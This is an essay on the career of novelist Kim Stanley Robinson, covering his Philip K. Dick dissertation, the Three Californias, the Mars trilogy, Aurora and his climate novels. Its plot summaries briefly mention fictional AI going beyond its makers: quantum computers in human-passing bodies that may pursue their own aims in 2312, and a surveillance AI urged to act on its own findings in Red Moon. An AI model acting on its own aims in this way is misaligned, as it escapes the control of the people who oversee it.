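# The career of Kim Stanley Robinson, from UC San Diego to climate fiction

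## Education, the dissertation on Philip K. Dick, and the first novels (1970–1990)

Kim Stanley Robinson (born 1952) is an American science fiction novelist who grew up in Orange County, California. He is best known for the Mars trilogy (1992–96), about settling Mars, and *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), a work of climate fiction. He trained as a literary scholar before he published his first novel.

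Three prizes recur in accounts of Robinson's career. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote each year for the Hugo Award. Professional science fiction and fantasy writers vote for the Nebula Award, which is dated to the year before it is presented, so Robinson's novella "The Blind Geometer" received the 1987 Nebula in 1988. The Locus Award is decided by a poll run by *Locus*, the field's trade magazine.

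### San Diego, Boston, Davis

Robinson enrolled at the University of California, San Diego in 1970. He began in history but soon moved to literature, expecting to become a teacher. According to Locus' profile *Kim Stanley Robinson*, he earned a BA in literature there in 1974, a master's in English from Boston University in 1975, and a doctorate in literature from San Diego in 1982. He took a break from the doctorate in 1978 and moved north to Davis, where he worked in a bookstore, according to *Kim Stanley Robinson* on the fan-run wiki KimStanleyRobinson.info. He also taught freshman composition, some of it at the University of California, Davis. In Darrell Schweitzer's *An Interview with Kim Stanley Robinson*, he says he taught composition for eleven years in all, starting in graduate school and continuing for a few years afterward.

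Robinson came to science fiction late. In 1969 he borrowed a Clifford Simak paperback, liked it, and started reading through the genre alphabetically. New Wave writers were then bringing modernist technique and new social subjects into science fiction, and he fell for it at once. Part of the appeal was that the genre dealt with rapid change, which he had seen at home when developers tore out the orange groves of his childhood to build suburbs. In Terry Bisson's interview *A Real Joy to Be Had* (2009), he remembered his reaction as "This is home, this is Orange County."

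One of Robinson's professors, Fredric Jameson (1934–2024), also liked science fiction. He subscribed to the magazine *Locus*, though as far as Robinson could tell he mentioned this only to fellow fans. Jameson taught at San Diego from 1967 to 1976 and became probably the best-known Marxist literary critic in the United States, mainly for arguing that postmodernism, which others had treated as a style, is the culture of a particular stage of capitalism.

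Jameson's great enthusiasm was Philip K. Dick (1928–1982), who wrote some forty science fiction novels, most of them fast and for little money. Jeet Heer's obituary *Fredric Jameson Named the System We Are Still Fighting* (2024) explains their appeal to a Marxist. Dick's characters live among copies, advertisements and broadcast images that invade their inner lives, and their ordinary small-town worlds keep turning out to be fakes. Jameson thought this conveyed the experience of living under consumer capitalism and made strange an economic order that most people take to be natural. Dick also wrote about groups, often stricken or half-dead ones, while most novelists wrote about individuals. In 1974, after a friendly visit from Jameson and others, Dick reported them to the FBI as agents of an imaginary conspiracy led by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem.

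Accounts differ on how much of Dick's work Robinson had read when Jameson encouraged him to write his thesis on it. According to the fan wiki, Robinson hardly knew the novels when Jameson proposed the topic. But Robinson told Bisson that in 1973 he met Dick in a hallway at California State University, Fullerton, after a lecture by the writer Harlan Ellison, and said how much he had enjoyed *Galactic Pot-Healer*. Dick looked at him as if he were insane. Few readers would start with that novel, so Robinson had probably read others. Both accounts could still be true, because Jameson had first sent Robinson to Fullerton to meet Willis McNelly, a professor at the university, which housed Dick's papers. McNelly then told him to come back for an Ellison lecture, evidently the same one, so Jameson's encouragement may well predate the meeting with Dick.

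### Who supervised the dissertation

Short accounts usually credit Fredric Jameson with supervising the dissertation. SF Encyclopedia's *Jameson, Fredric* says that he supervised it, an essay in the California magazine Alta calls him the adviser, and Locus' obituary *Fredric Jameson (1934-2024)* says he oversaw it "while in California". The dates make this hard to accept as it stands. Robinson returned to San Diego for the doctorate in 1975. Jameson left for Yale in 1976 and stayed there until 1983, then moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, though some biographies omit the Yale years. The two could have overlapped on campus as supervisor and doctoral student for about a year, and Robinson finished six years after Jameson left.

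Robinson told Derrick O'Keefe in *Imagining the End of Capitalism With Kim Stanley Robinson* (2020) that Jameson was his first supervisor and stayed on the committee after moving to Yale, but that his undergraduate adviser took over the supervision. That adviser was Donald Wesling, who has written that he directed the dissertation. Heer also says that Jameson began the supervision and Wesling finished it.

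The oldest and best evidence of Jameson's and Wesling's roles is in the acknowledgments to the published version of the dissertation, *The Novels of Philip K. Dick* (1984). Robinson thanks Jameson, "who first encouraged me in my work on Dick" and who taught him a great deal in conversation. His last and warmest thanks go to Wesling, "my teacher and advisor", to whom he says the book owes its existence. So Wesling directed the dissertation that Robinson submitted, and Jameson prompted him to start it.

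It is unclear whether Jameson formally sat on the committee. Gerry Canavan's bibliography *Kim Stanley Robinson* (2019) lists him as a member, in line with the O'Keefe interview. In the 1984 acknowledgments, Robinson names four members, but Jameson is not among them. Neither is Wesling, and Robinson thanks both men separately, so the omission is weak evidence that Jameson was not a member.

### What Robinson argued about Dick

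Robinson writes that in the 1940s the editor John W. Campbell and his magazine *Astounding* established a picture of the future that most American science fiction writers shared. In his theory of the genre, every science fiction writer distorts the present world. If the distortions are random, today's values survive unchanged thousands of years into the future and seem eternal. Systematic distortions, based on an underlying metaphor, expose how the present world works. Robinson considers Dick the best example of systematic distortion because, by giving existing institutions a future, Dick showed that they also had a history and could have been different.

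Dick published sixteen novels in five years in the mid-1960s. In his study of Dick, Robinson calls several of Dick's books trivial commercial efforts and finds borrowed plots and poor prose in others. He also suspects that Dick had not consciously worked out the political analyses that make the good novels good. He therefore spends much of the study working out which novels succeed and why others fail with the same materials.

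The nine chapters follow Dick's career. In *Whose "Failure of Scholarship"?* (1987), a reply to a critic, Robinson described their plan as a tension between Dick the realist and Dick the science fiction writer. Dick wrote both kinds of novel in the 1950s, devoted himself to science fiction in the 1960s and returned to realism in the 1980s. Robinson had to read the realist novels of the 1950s in manuscript at Fullerton, where, according to *The Non-Science Fiction Novels Of Philip K. Dick (1928–82)*, they went largely unread except by scholars like him.

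Wesling remembers the dissertation as a study of Dick's character systems, a phrase also found in the title of Jameson's 1975 essay on Dick's novel *Dr. Bloodmoney*. This approach treats characters as positions in a structure before treating them as people. A hostile review by Merritt Abrash, *A Failure of Scholarship* (1985), shows how Robinson applied it. Robinson proposed that many of Dick's novels run along an axis between a "big protagonist", who is ambitious, ruthless, isolated and often vulgar, and a "little protagonist". Abrash thought this plausible but pointed out that two of the characters Robinson called big protagonists do not fit. One is Tagomi in *The Man in the High Castle* (1962), Dick's novel about an America that lost the Second World War, who may be isolated but is hardly ruthless. The objection is fair, and Robinson did not address it in his reply.

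Robinson gives *The Man in the High Castle* ten pages, one of the longer readings in a short book. Abrash complained mainly that these pages say nothing about Taoism or the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination, which other critics considered central to the novel. Robinson answered that a critic should use earlier work where it helps and otherwise get on with his own thoughts. He gives *Dr. Bloodmoney* a page and a half, arguing only that its world after nuclear war is a Jeffersonian pastoral. He mentions none of its characters, which is strange in a study of character systems. Perhaps he saw no point in repeating Jameson's analysis of the novel's character system, though he said he allotted space by how much each book revealed about Dick's growth as an artist.

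Abrash enjoyed the book but predicted that it would drop from sight once newer studies appeared. It has lasted better than Abrash predicted. KimStanleyRobinson.info's *The Novels Of Philip K. Dick* records a second printing in 1989 and French and German translations in 2005, and the journal Science Fiction Studies included the whole quarrel in its collected volume on Dick. SF Encyclopedia's *Robinson, Kim Stanley* describes the study as still useful, although the large amount of later work on Dick has superseded parts of it.

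### First stories

Robinson was slowly writing fiction throughout this period. At the Ellison lecture he had asked for the address of Clarion, a six-week workshop for aspiring science fiction writers, and he attended it in 1975. Damon Knight, one of his six teachers there, edited the anthology series *Orbit* and took "Coming Back to Dixieland" and "In Pierson's Orchestra" for *Orbit 18*, which the SF Encyclopedia dates to 1975 and Locus to 1976. Robinson credits Knight with convincing him, at twenty-two, that he could be a professional. Ursula K. Le Guin also taught him, and he acknowledged his debt to her in a 2018 talk, *Learning From Le Guin*.

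Robinson published only about ten stories before his doctorate. In the late 1970s he read Proust, whose long, clear sentences persuaded him that a modernist did not have to be difficult.

"In Pierson's Orchestra" later became the opening of *The Memory of Whiteness* (1985), in which a musician tours the solar system. *Icehenge* (1984) is the more interesting of Robinson's early space novels. It gives three incompatible explanations of a monument found on Pluto. In *Henry Farrell talks to Kim Stanley Robinson* (2024), Robinson says that as a boy he loved fake archaeology, the books claiming that Phoenicians or Welshmen got to America first. He wrote both novels in pieces, in the same years as *The Wild Shore*.

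### Three Californias

*The Wild Shore* (1984), *The Gold Coast* (1988) and *Pacific Edge* (1990) are usually called a trilogy, though each is set in a different future of Orange County and none continues another. Much the same characters, with much the same relationships, reappear in each book under new names, while the history around them changes, as in a controlled experiment. The SF Encyclopedia doubts that anyone had tried this before or has since.

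In *The Wild Shore*, a catastrophe has ruined the United States, and Orange County survives as a sheltered enclave. Its people dream of restoring American supremacy, but they fail because they know almost nothing of the outside world. The novel won the Locus Award for best first novel and was nominated for a Nebula. *The Gold Coast* is a dystopia that involves no catastrophe and extrapolates the Orange County of the 1980s a few decades ahead, when it is polluted, corrupt and desperately overcrowded. It won none of the major prizes, but it is Robinson's favourite.

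*Pacific Edge* is the utopia. Robinson uses that word for a society that is better than ours but still in conflict, and that is reached by steps a reader can follow. In this novel, the steps are laws that limit the size of companies and strictly control pollution and land use. People still lose those they love, and they still die, which Robinson told Bisson would be drama enough. The novel won the juried John W. Campbell Memorial Award. The SF Encyclopedia finds that it also shows that imagining a living utopia is nearly impossible, and is not convinced that constant softball amounts to one.

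Robinson says that reading all of Jameson's work gave him a good basis for understanding world history, and Heer sees Jameson's influence in the novels' treatment of history as an unfinished contest between classes. The trilogy's design also looks like the thesis on Dick turned into fiction. If one future history shows that institutions are contingent, three future histories of the same county show it three times. The link is plausible because Robinson published the Dick book and *The Wild Shore* in the same year, but it is an inference from the similarity between the thesis and the trilogy.

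Alta's essay goes further and finds Jameson's account of postmodernism in *The Gold Coast*, whose hero, Jim, writes a history of Orange County inside the novel. The case for this influence is weaker, because Jim is also a composition teacher mourning the orange groves, and Robinson could have written that character without Jameson's theory.

According to the fan wiki, Robinson thought of the three futures while driving to see his parents, when he passed from the sprawl into the empty land of the Marine base at Camp Pendleton. The setting came from his home town, which he told Bisson seemed an "end case for America", where people moving west ran out of land and had to make something of what they had. He cites Edward Bellamy, H. G. Wells and Ernest Callenbach's *Ecotopia* as examples of the power of utopian fiction.

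Robinson and Jameson disagree about utopia. Jameson came to define it as a meditation on the impossible. Robinson told O'Keefe that he had never liked the gap that utopian writers nearly always put between their good society and real history. *Pacific Edge*, with its company law and zoning, is an early attempt to close that gap.

### "Humanist"

While these novels were coming out, critics and fellow writers divided the younger science fiction authors into cyberpunks and "humanists", and counted Robinson among the humanists. The cyberpunks, led by William Gibson, wrote about computer networks, corporate power and street crime.

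The SF Encyclopedia calls the contrast contrived and "a distinction without content". It argues that Robinson fits the opposing categories equally well and that his work is distinctive for discarding them. He could, for example, be called a hard science fiction humanist, where "hard" means strict about the science. *The Gold Coast* supports this view, since its corrupt, overbuilt near-future California would be familiar to a cyberpunk writer. The label also set Robinson against Gibson, whom Robinson's own teacher, Jameson, admired and thought exceptional at depicting postmodern reality.

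Robinson was ruder, telling Bisson that certain cyberpunks had needed somebody to mug, that others then invented a school to oppose them, and that literary schools are marketing ploys anyway. The label has still stuck to him, and the fan wiki repeats it. He recalled that once the Mars books appeared, people suddenly called him "hard SF", which he did not think fitted either.

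## The Mars trilogy and the later novels about space

After finishing the Three Californias, Robinson turned in 1989 to the Mars trilogy, published as *Red Mars* (1992), *Green Mars* (1993) and *Blue Mars* (1996). The story begins with the first colonial voyage to Mars in 2026 and ends in 2212. The settlers terraform the planet, altering its air, temperature and surface so that life from Earth can survive there, and fight over whether they should. The titles refer to the stages of this change, from bare rock to plants to open water.

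Robinson still thinks of the three books as one novel. He had meant to call it *Green Mars*, and in 1985 he gave that title to an otherwise unconnected novella about a climb, mainly so that no one else would use it first.

### Thirteen years of reading

NASA's Viking orbiters and landers reached Mars in 1976 and, as Robinson told John Knych's reading group, "handed Mars to us on a plate". He estimated that they sent back millions of times more information than people had before. Mars had frozen water and a little over a third of Earth's gravity, so people began to ask whether it could be made habitable. The Case for Mars, a student club at the University of Colorado, held conferences and published the papers in huge turquoise paperbacks. Robinson read them and contacted the members, especially the planetary scientist Chris McKay. He read about Mars for thirteen years before he started the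 trilogy, and finished its last volume, *Blue Mars*, in October 1995.

Each long chapter of the Mars books follows one settler in the third person. Robinson says he got this method from Philip K. Dick, the subject of his dissertation, though he also finds it in Faulkner. Melville and Proust gave him the confidence to be patient and explain everything.

### The First Hundred

*Red Mars* opens with the murder of John Boone, the first man on Mars. Frank Chalmers, a leader of the American contingent, sets the killing in motion. Both men belong to the First Hundred, the picked crew of mostly American and Russian scientists who found the colony, and much of the book goes back to explain what led to the murder.

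Ordinary settlers would die long before Mars had breathable air, so Robinson introduces a longevity treatment. Scientists on Mars develop it in the first book, and it keeps some of the First Hundred alive past the age of 200, long enough to see what became of the things they argued for as newcomers. Restrictions on who may have the treatment help push Earth, which is crowded and in debt, towards war. In *Blue Mars* the treatment begins to fail. The very old lose their memories, and some who seem healthy die suddenly of a "quick decline" that nobody can explain. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Robinson deliberately weakens the continuity these long lives provide, to resist a taste for the superhuman that he shares with other hard science fiction writers.

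### Sax Russell and Ann Clayborne

In the Mars trilogy, the physicist Sax Russell wants to terraform Mars. He argues that life is the scarcest thing in the known universe, so people who can spread it have a duty to. In his view, the colonists began altering Mars when they landed, and the only question left is how far to go. He adds that beauty and meaning come from minds, and that Mars is only a collection of atoms without anyone to see it.

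Ann Clayborne, a geologist, replies that Sax values consciousness too highly and rock too little. She argues that Mars has a history of billions of years in which humans played no part, and that being able to remake a planet doesn't give people the right to do it. Her practical argument is that terraforming would destroy the evidence of that history, including any trace of native life, before anyone had studied it. This argument has aged better than anything Sax says, and Robinson now gives possible Martian bacteria as one of his own reasons for going slowly.

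Sax wins when the United Nations body in charge of Mars approves terraforming. The settlers drill deep shafts to release heat, thicken the atmosphere with an engineered mixture of gases, and set off nuclear explosions under the permafrost to free water. Continent-sized mirrors in orbit come later. But Sax spends much of *Blue Mars* wanting Ann's forgiveness. When Ann, who is depressed and has refused further longevity treatment, falls into a coma, he has the treatment given to her against her will, much as he had changed Mars over her objections. A drug that restores memory then reveals that the two were in love before they left Earth. This is a sentimental end to a serious ethical dispute, though Robinson also settles it politically, in the constitution.

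### Independence, courts and firms

By the middle of the 21st century, corporations more powerful than most states effectively control Mars. The settlers revolt in 2061 and lose, because Earth's troops use more violence than the rebels expected and people who depend on sealed towns are easy to kill. A second revolution succeeds in the 2120s, largely because volcanoes erupt under the West Antarctic ice sheet and Earth is preoccupied with rising seas. This step towards utopia therefore depends largely on an eruption that nobody could have planned.

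After independence, delegates write a constitution, which Robinson drafted and included in the story collection *The Martians* (1999). Most towns govern themselves under a common legislature, and separate court systems handle ordinary and environmental law. Ann's party, the Reds, lost the argument over terraforming but can still obstruct the constitution, so the other delegates give it seats on the environmental court in exchange for its support.

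The economic clauses come from Vlad Taneev, one of the inventors of the longevity treatment. He asks why people who govern themselves as citizens should give up that right when they go to work. Under his scheme, workers own their firms and choose their own managers, and associations of these cooperatives provide credit and regulate trade.

Shortly before his death, Boone gives a speech on the volcano Olympus Mons, saying that the contest is now between democracy and capitalism. Robinson wrote the speech in 1989, after a decade of Reagan and Thatcher, and Jameson had trained him to look first at the economy. He told Knych's group that socialists had been saying the same since about 1880. He also granted that this was only one analysis among several, and that many people think capitalism and democracy belong together. He now thinks he was quite wrong to cast the United Nations as the counterweight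 to the corporations.

### Awards and criticism

*Red Mars* won the 1993 Nebula, presented in 1994. *Green Mars* won the Hugo and the Locus Award in 1994, and *Blue Mars* won both in 1997.

The SF Encyclopedia ranks the trilogy far above the early space novels. It describes Robinson as trying to argue for his future as a sound extrapolation from human history. It credits him with thorough research on Mars and terraforming, though it calls the arguments long and sometimes dogged. It concludes that the trilogy cautiously favors Sax's position.

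Gregory Benford, another science fiction novelist, is less impressed by the politics. In a 2015 review of a later novel, he complains that Robinson has always favoured collective government without markets or even currencies, "yet somehow resources get distributed, conflicts get worked out". This is half wrong about the Mars books, where the conflicts take two revolutions and a great deal of bargaining to work out, and the cooperatives trade with one another. The complaint is fairer about the cooperatives themselves, because Robinson lets the delegates argue for them at length but shows much less of them doing business.

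### *2312*

*2312* (2012) has a different future history from the trilogy's, though Mars is terraformed and people live very long lives in it too. Robinson began developing its setting before the trilogy. He told Joel McKinnon, host of the podcast *Seldon Crisis*, that he worked out a solar system full of human outposts for *The Memory of Whiteness* and *Icehenge* and has been returning to it ever since. The novel won the 2012 Nebula.

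In *2312*, people live on Mercury, on the moons of Saturn and inside hollowed-out asteroids called terraria, many of which shelter animals that have lost their habitats on Earth. Earth is hot, flooded and still largely poor. Historians in the novel call the years from 2005 to 2060 "the Dithering", because people knew what was happening to the climate and did too little about it. Mars wins its freedom in the Mars trilogy and becomes an example to Earth, but in *2312* the wealth and skill of people who have settled most of the solar system have not repaired Earth.

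The plot begins with a death on Mercury and an attack on its only city. The investigators come to suspect the quantum computers, or "qubes", that everyone relies on. Someone has put qubes into bodies that pass for human, and they may have begun to pursue their own aims. The heroine, Swan Er Hong, has a qube called Pauline implanted in her head. Robinson gives nearly all his thinking computers that name, after a poem by Robert Browning.

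The terraria can hold only small animal populations, a weakness that matters for his next space novel. In 2015, the novelist Stephen Baxter, the physicist James Benford and the neuroscientist Joseph Miller calculated that a terrarium with 160 square kilometres of inner surface would have room for about four wolf packs, or some forty wolves. A population that small is hard to keep genetically healthy, although a terrarium near Earth can at least bring in more wolves.

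### *Aurora*

*Aurora* (2015) is set on a generation starship, a spacecraft so slow that the people who arrive are descendants of those who left. The ship leaves the solar system in 2545 at a tenth of the speed of light, carrying about 2,000 people and 24 enclosed landscapes, and takes some 170 years to reach the star Tau Ceti. The people on board can't bring in anything from outside. The moon they mean to settle turns out to harbour something like a prion, a misfolded protein, which kills the first settlers. The survivors quarrel violently, then some stay to try another world while the rest turn the ship round and go home.

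Robinson first wrote the novel with an ordinary narrator, and found he was writing a prison story that depressed him. Then he dreamed that the ship told him it needed to narrate, and he threw out all his drafts except the first and last chapters. In the finished book, the chief engineer, Devi, tells the ship's computer to write an account of the voyage. The computer has recordings of every room for the whole voyage and no idea what to leave out, so it has to learn what people consider significant, partly by reading novels. Robinson told McKinnon that this made the book fun to write. The computer calls itself "we" until the end of its narration, when it says "I" just before it is destroyed in a pass around the Sun. Robinson wanted the returning travellers to reach Earth as orphans, without the mind that had looked after them. No human character could live through the whole voyage, so the computer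 provides the long memory that the longevity treatment provided in the Mars trilogy.

After the novel came out, the writer Cory Doctorow asked Robinson to put its case in an essay, which became "Our Generation Ships Will Sink" (2015), published on the website Boing Boing. He set out a compact version soon afterwards in Scientific American, as *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*

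Robinson's argument starts with the distance to Tau Ceti, which is about twelve light years. He gives this as 100 billion times the distance to the Moon. The correct figure is about 300 million, but the voyage would still take centuries, too long to live on stored supplies, so the travellers need an ark that recycles everything. The ark should be large because small closed ecosystems are unstable, but it should also be small because every extra tonne takes more fuel to slow down at the destination. Robinson suspects that no size meets both requirements.

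The human body also depends on a vast population of microbes that evolved with it under Earth's gravity, magnetic field and sunlight. Nobody can calculate in advance which of these conditions an ark could do without, so the voyage would be an experiment on its passengers. Even if the first generation volunteered, their children would have no choice. To keep the ark working, the crew would have to control births and assign jobs. Robinson expects this to produce something close to a totalitarian state, and he doubts it would stay stable for generations.

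If the ark arrives anyway, the new world is either alive, in which case it may be poisonous, or dead, in which case it needs centuries of terraforming. The ark must keep working all that time without a serious failure. The travellers might not even be able to tell whether the world is alive.

### The case against *Aurora*

Benford calls the novel a stacked deck. Robinson's scientists think the moon is lifeless although its air is full of oxygen, which rusting should have used up unless something living kept replacing it. A pathogen then appears on a world that seems to have no other biology. The ship's computer becomes wise just when the crew needs governing, and a method of freezing people arrives from Earth just in time to get the main characters home. Benford also rejects the argument about consent, because emigrants have always chosen for their descendants.

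Baxter and colleagues checked the science and agreed about the oxygen and the pathogen. A prion works by misfolding proteins, so it makes little sense on a moon with no proteins, and there is no obvious reason it would fit human ones. They also criticized the engineering. By their estimate, the lasers that launch the ship would need about 100,000 terawatts, compared with a world electrical output of about 18, and the ship could not slow down on its return in the way Robinson describes.

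Correcting the mistakes about propulsion strengthens Robinson's case, because they make the journey easier than it would really be. The mistakes about the moon hurt the novel, but the essay does not rely on the prion, only on the choice between a living world and a dead one. Baxter and colleagues found the slow failure of the ship's ecology credible, and thought that closed ecosystems might prove a worse obstacle than propulsion. The argument about consent also holds, because a child on an ark cannot leave, whereas an emigrant's child could usually leave a failing colony.

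The freezing is the most damaging point, because most of the problems with arks disappear if travellers can sleep through the voyage. In the novel, people on Earth see this at once and launch new expeditions. The Scientific American essay does not discuss freezing.

In his review, *Kim Stanley Robinson's "Aurora"*, Doctorow conceded that the novel's disasters are contrived, but wrote that the easy time other writers had always given their colonists was contrived too. That is a good defence of the novel, but it doesn't show that starflight is impossible.

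Robinson has gone back and forth on whether starflight is impossible. In 2012, as Benford reports, he said "It's a joke and a waste of time to think about starships". In an online chat about *Aurora*, quoted by Kimon in *There Is No Planet B!* (2016), he allowed that starflight was not absolutely impossible and might suit the year 5000. In the Scientific American essay he also stops short of calling it impossible, and asks for a sustainable civilisation on Earth, a trial ark in orbit round the Sun and robotic surveys before anyone sets out. Yet in 2019 he told Fred Nadis, in *Hold the Starships* (2020), that some of the problems were unsolvable by any technology he could believe in. By early 2023 he had softened his position again. He told McKinnon that his wife had repeatedly told him to stop saying "impossible". He now says "extremely difficult and extremely unlikely", which is as much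 as the evidence supports.

Robinson has been more consistent about why it matters. He thinks people who believe humanity has somewhere else to go will take worse care of Earth.

### *Red Moon*

Robinson returned closer to Earth in *Red Moon* (2018), set about thirty years in the future, when China dominates the Moon. Fred Fredericks, an American technician, arrives there to deliver a secure telephone and becomes a murder suspect. He goes on the run with Chan Qi, a leader of China's migrant workers and the pregnant daughter of a senior Chinese official. Meanwhile, an analyst inside the Chinese surveillance system is training an artificial intelligence to search the data the state collects, and urges the AI to act on what it finds.

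The bases on this Moon belong to governments on Earth, and no new society forms there. The main upheaval takes place in Beijing. The SF Encyclopedia finds that the young couple serve mainly to prompt reflection on the future, more than Robinson's characters usually do.

### What he says about Mars now

Robinson told Nadis that the trilogy is "a good novel, but not a good blueprint". Since he wrote it, spacecraft have found perchlorates, salts poisonous to people, in the Martian soil, and the planet seems to have too little nitrogen for plants. Cosmic rays may damage the brains of anyone who stays long. Bacteria may survive deep underground, so settlers could face the same choice as in *Aurora*, between a living world and a dead one.

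Robinson would like people to go to Mars and staff scientific stations in rotating crews, as they do in Antarctica. He thinks terraforming should wait until Earth has a just and sustainable civilisation, and that it might then start centuries from now and take thousands of years.

Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, wants to go much faster. In 2024 he predicted people on Mars within ten years and a city within thirty, as Henry Wismayer recounts in *The Mars Delusion* (2026). Robinson has admired the rockets, and in an interview with In These Times, *Kim Stanley Robinson Makes the Socialist Case for Space Exploration*, he admitted surprise at how quickly SpaceX had progressed, but he called the Mars plan "still a science fiction story". In 2016, in remarks that Kimon reprints, he had compared it to the old story of a boy who builds a moon rocket in his backyard, and said that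 the idea of Mars as a lifeboat was wrong practically and morally. In 2023 he told McKinnon that the idea was dangerous because Musk has such influence over the young.

Musk has also proposed warming Mars with nuclear explosions over its poles. Stranger's Guide, which interviewed Robinson about his influence on Musk, treats this as a more extreme version of the trilogy's orbital mirrors. Robinson's settlers also use nuclear explosives, so the proposal is closer to the trilogy than that comparison suggests.

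Supporters of settlement feel that Robinson has deserted them. Robert Zubrin belonged to the Colorado group whose papers informed the trilogy, and Robinson later sat on the board of Zubrin's Mars Society. Zubrin now accuses him of believing in limits to growth, an idea Zubrin considers dangerously Malthusian. Robinson answers that there are physical limits but that he favours clean growth, and that Zubrin has ignored everything learned about Mars since 1985. John Strickland, in *The Earth, space settlement, and the hard drive analogy*, says that Robinson has forgotten the point of his own trilogy, in which people survive by remaking their surroundings. He adds that SpaceX has, in principle, solved the problem of landing large craft on Mars. Even if that is true, settlers would still face perchlorates and radiation.

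Robinson has grown blunter about emigrating to Mars. When asked in 2025 whether people would really go there or whether the talk was a distraction from saving Earth, he replied "Mostly the latter", according to *'Mars can't save you,' says Kim Stanley Robinson*. New Scientist published his comment *Author of Red Mars calls 'bullshit' on emigrating to the planet* in the spring of 2026, the year in which the First Hundred set out in the trilogy. By then SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in the comments on the blog post *Mars as a refuge for humanity?* (2024).

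## Novels about Earth and its climate, from Antarctica to The Ministry for the Future

In the Mars trilogy, Earth's rising seas matter mainly because they keep Earth's governments too busy to hold on to Mars. In 1995, the year he finished the trilogy, Robinson stayed in Antarctica as a guest of the National Science Foundation, which runs the American polar bases. Over the next 25 years, climate became central to his fiction.

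### *Antarctica*

*Antarctica* (1997) takes place mostly around McMurdo Station, the largest settlement on the continent. X is a young man who does odd jobs at the base, Val is a trek guide who has grown sick of her clients, and Wade Norton works for Phil Chase, a senator from California. Saboteurs attack an oil-drilling camp and cut communications, though they try not to kill anyone. Robinson admires the scientists at McMurdo, but he also pays attention to the support staff who cook and drive for them. These workers have poor jobs and little say, and they come to favour running the base's services as a cooperative, much like the worker-owned firms in his Mars novels.

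Robinson introduces climate in *Antarctica* through a dispute among geologists over whether much of the East Antarctic ice sheet melted some three million years ago, when the world was only a few degrees warmer than today. If it did, it could melt again, and it holds enough water to raise sea level by about fifty metres.

Some reviewers of *Antarctica* found that its technical and historical detail slowed the story, a complaint made about Robinson's work ever since. The novel earned a Locus nomination. Robinson has made two research trips to the continent, according to Feng (2026) in *Kim Stanley Robinson discusses his book 'The Best Journey in the World'*. The title of that nonfiction book reverses that of *The Worst Journey in the World*, Apsley Cherry-Garrard's memoir of Scott's last expedition.

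*The Years of Rice and Salt* (2002) is an alternate history in which plague kills nearly everyone in Europe, and China and the Islamic world shape the next seven centuries. It won the Locus Award.

### Science in the Capital

Robinson returned to climate, and to the NSF, in a trilogy that opens with *Forty Signs of Rain* (2004). *Fifty Degrees Below* followed a year later, and *Sixty Days and Counting* completed the story in 2007. Most of the characters are scientists and officials in Washington, and the climate changes abruptly, within a few years. Wolfe (2020) recalls in his review of *The Ministry for the Future* that Robinson had "inundated and then frozen the DC area". A storm floods the capital at the end of the first book. In the second, the Atlantic current that warms the north stalls, because it depends on cold, salty water sinking in the far north and fresh meltwater is too light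 to sink. A fleet of ships eventually pours salt into the ocean to restart the current.

Frank Vanderwal, a scientist on loan to the NSF, thinks the agency is too passive. It waits for researchers to propose projects and then hands out money, when it could decide which problems most need solving. After the flood he stays on to help change this. The NSF has a small budget by Washington standards and no authority over power stations or farms, so its staff must persuade others to act. Their job becomes much easier when Phil Chase, the senator who also appears in *Antarctica*, wins the presidency.

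Robinson's faith in scientists is attractive, but the plot relies heavily on Chase's victory. The owners of coal and oil are a weaker obstacle in these novels than they have been in Washington. Robinson later condensed the three books into one volume, *Green Earth* (2015). In between, he wrote *2312*. Prengaman (2026) reports in *Kim Stanley Robinson won't read aloud his climate disaster scene* that climate scientists and journalists have since adopted that novel's name for the wasted decades, "the Dithering".

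### *New York 2140*

In *New York 2140* (2017), the sea has risen fifty feet in two surges, and most of Manhattan below 46th Street is flooded. People live on the upper floors and travel by boat. Scientists consider a rise of three to fifteen feet more likely by 2140. Robinson has called his figure possible but extreme. He wanted a date early enough that readers would still recognise the city.

The plot of *New York 2140* is about who owns the flooded half of Manhattan. After the floods, the buildings there were worth almost nothing, so people without money moved in, repaired them and formed cooperatives. One cooperative runs the old MetLife Tower, where most of the main characters live. The repairs have made the area valuable again, and investors want it back. An anonymous buyer bids for the tower, and somebody starts damaging it. Franklin Garr, a trader who lives there, has built an index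 that lets people bet on property between the tide lines. Prices keep rising even though buildings are collapsing, and banks have lent heavily against the property, as they did against American houses before 2008.

A hurricane then wrecks much of the poorer housing. The homeless march uptown to half-empty towers that the rich own as investments, but private guards keep the marchers out. Householders across the country respond by refusing to pay rent, mortgages and other debts. Robinson bases this on a real weakness of banks, which lend far more than they own. If a bank has lent $100 for every $5 of its own money, it is insolvent once borrowers default on more than 5% of what they owe.

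In 2008, governments rescued the big American banks and left them in private hands. In Robinson's second crisis, the housing lawyer Charlotte Armstrong pushes the government to save only those banks that accept public ownership, so that profits that used to go to shareholders can pay for public needs. Her former husband is the head of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Her plan has a precedent in General Motors, in which Washington took a majority stake in 2009.

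Robinson wrote in *Response* (2021) that strikes are the climax of both *New York 2140* and *Red Moon*. *New York 2140* was a Hugo finalist. Its flood has already happened, and the novel never shows anyone preventing one. Robinson set his next climate novel much closer to the present.

### The heat wave and the agency in Zurich

*The Ministry for the Future* (2020) opens in 2025 in a town in Uttar Pradesh, northern India, during a heat wave that stretches from Gujarat to Bengal. Madden (2021), in *Imagining an ecosocialist future*, puts its wet-bulb temperature above 35°C. A thermometer with a wet cloth round its bulb measures this temperature, which depends on both heat and humidity and is the lowest that evaporation can cool something to. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, sweating no longer cools the body, and even healthy people in the shade die within hours.

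The electricity fails and the generators run out of fuel. People die on rooftops and in the streets, and then in the lake where they went to cool down. Frank May, a young American aid worker, is the town's only survivor. The heat kills 20 million people across the region.

The temperature and humidity figures at the start of *The Ministry for the Future* are wrong. In the passage reproduced on BingeBooks' page for the novel, Frank's phone shows 38°C and about 35 per cent humidity at six in the morning, and Robinson writes that this would recently have been among the highest wet-bulb temperatures ever recorded. Those figures give a wet-bulb temperature of about 26°C, which is not unusual for summer in India. At 38°C, the humidity would have to be around 80 per cent to reach the deadly limit.

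The economist Suresh Naidu notes in *This Is How It Gets Better* (2021) that a heat wave in South India killed more than 2,000 people in 2015. The death toll in Robinson's novel is ten thousand times higher and depends on a power cut as well as the heat. Naidu still found the scene plausible within a decade or so.

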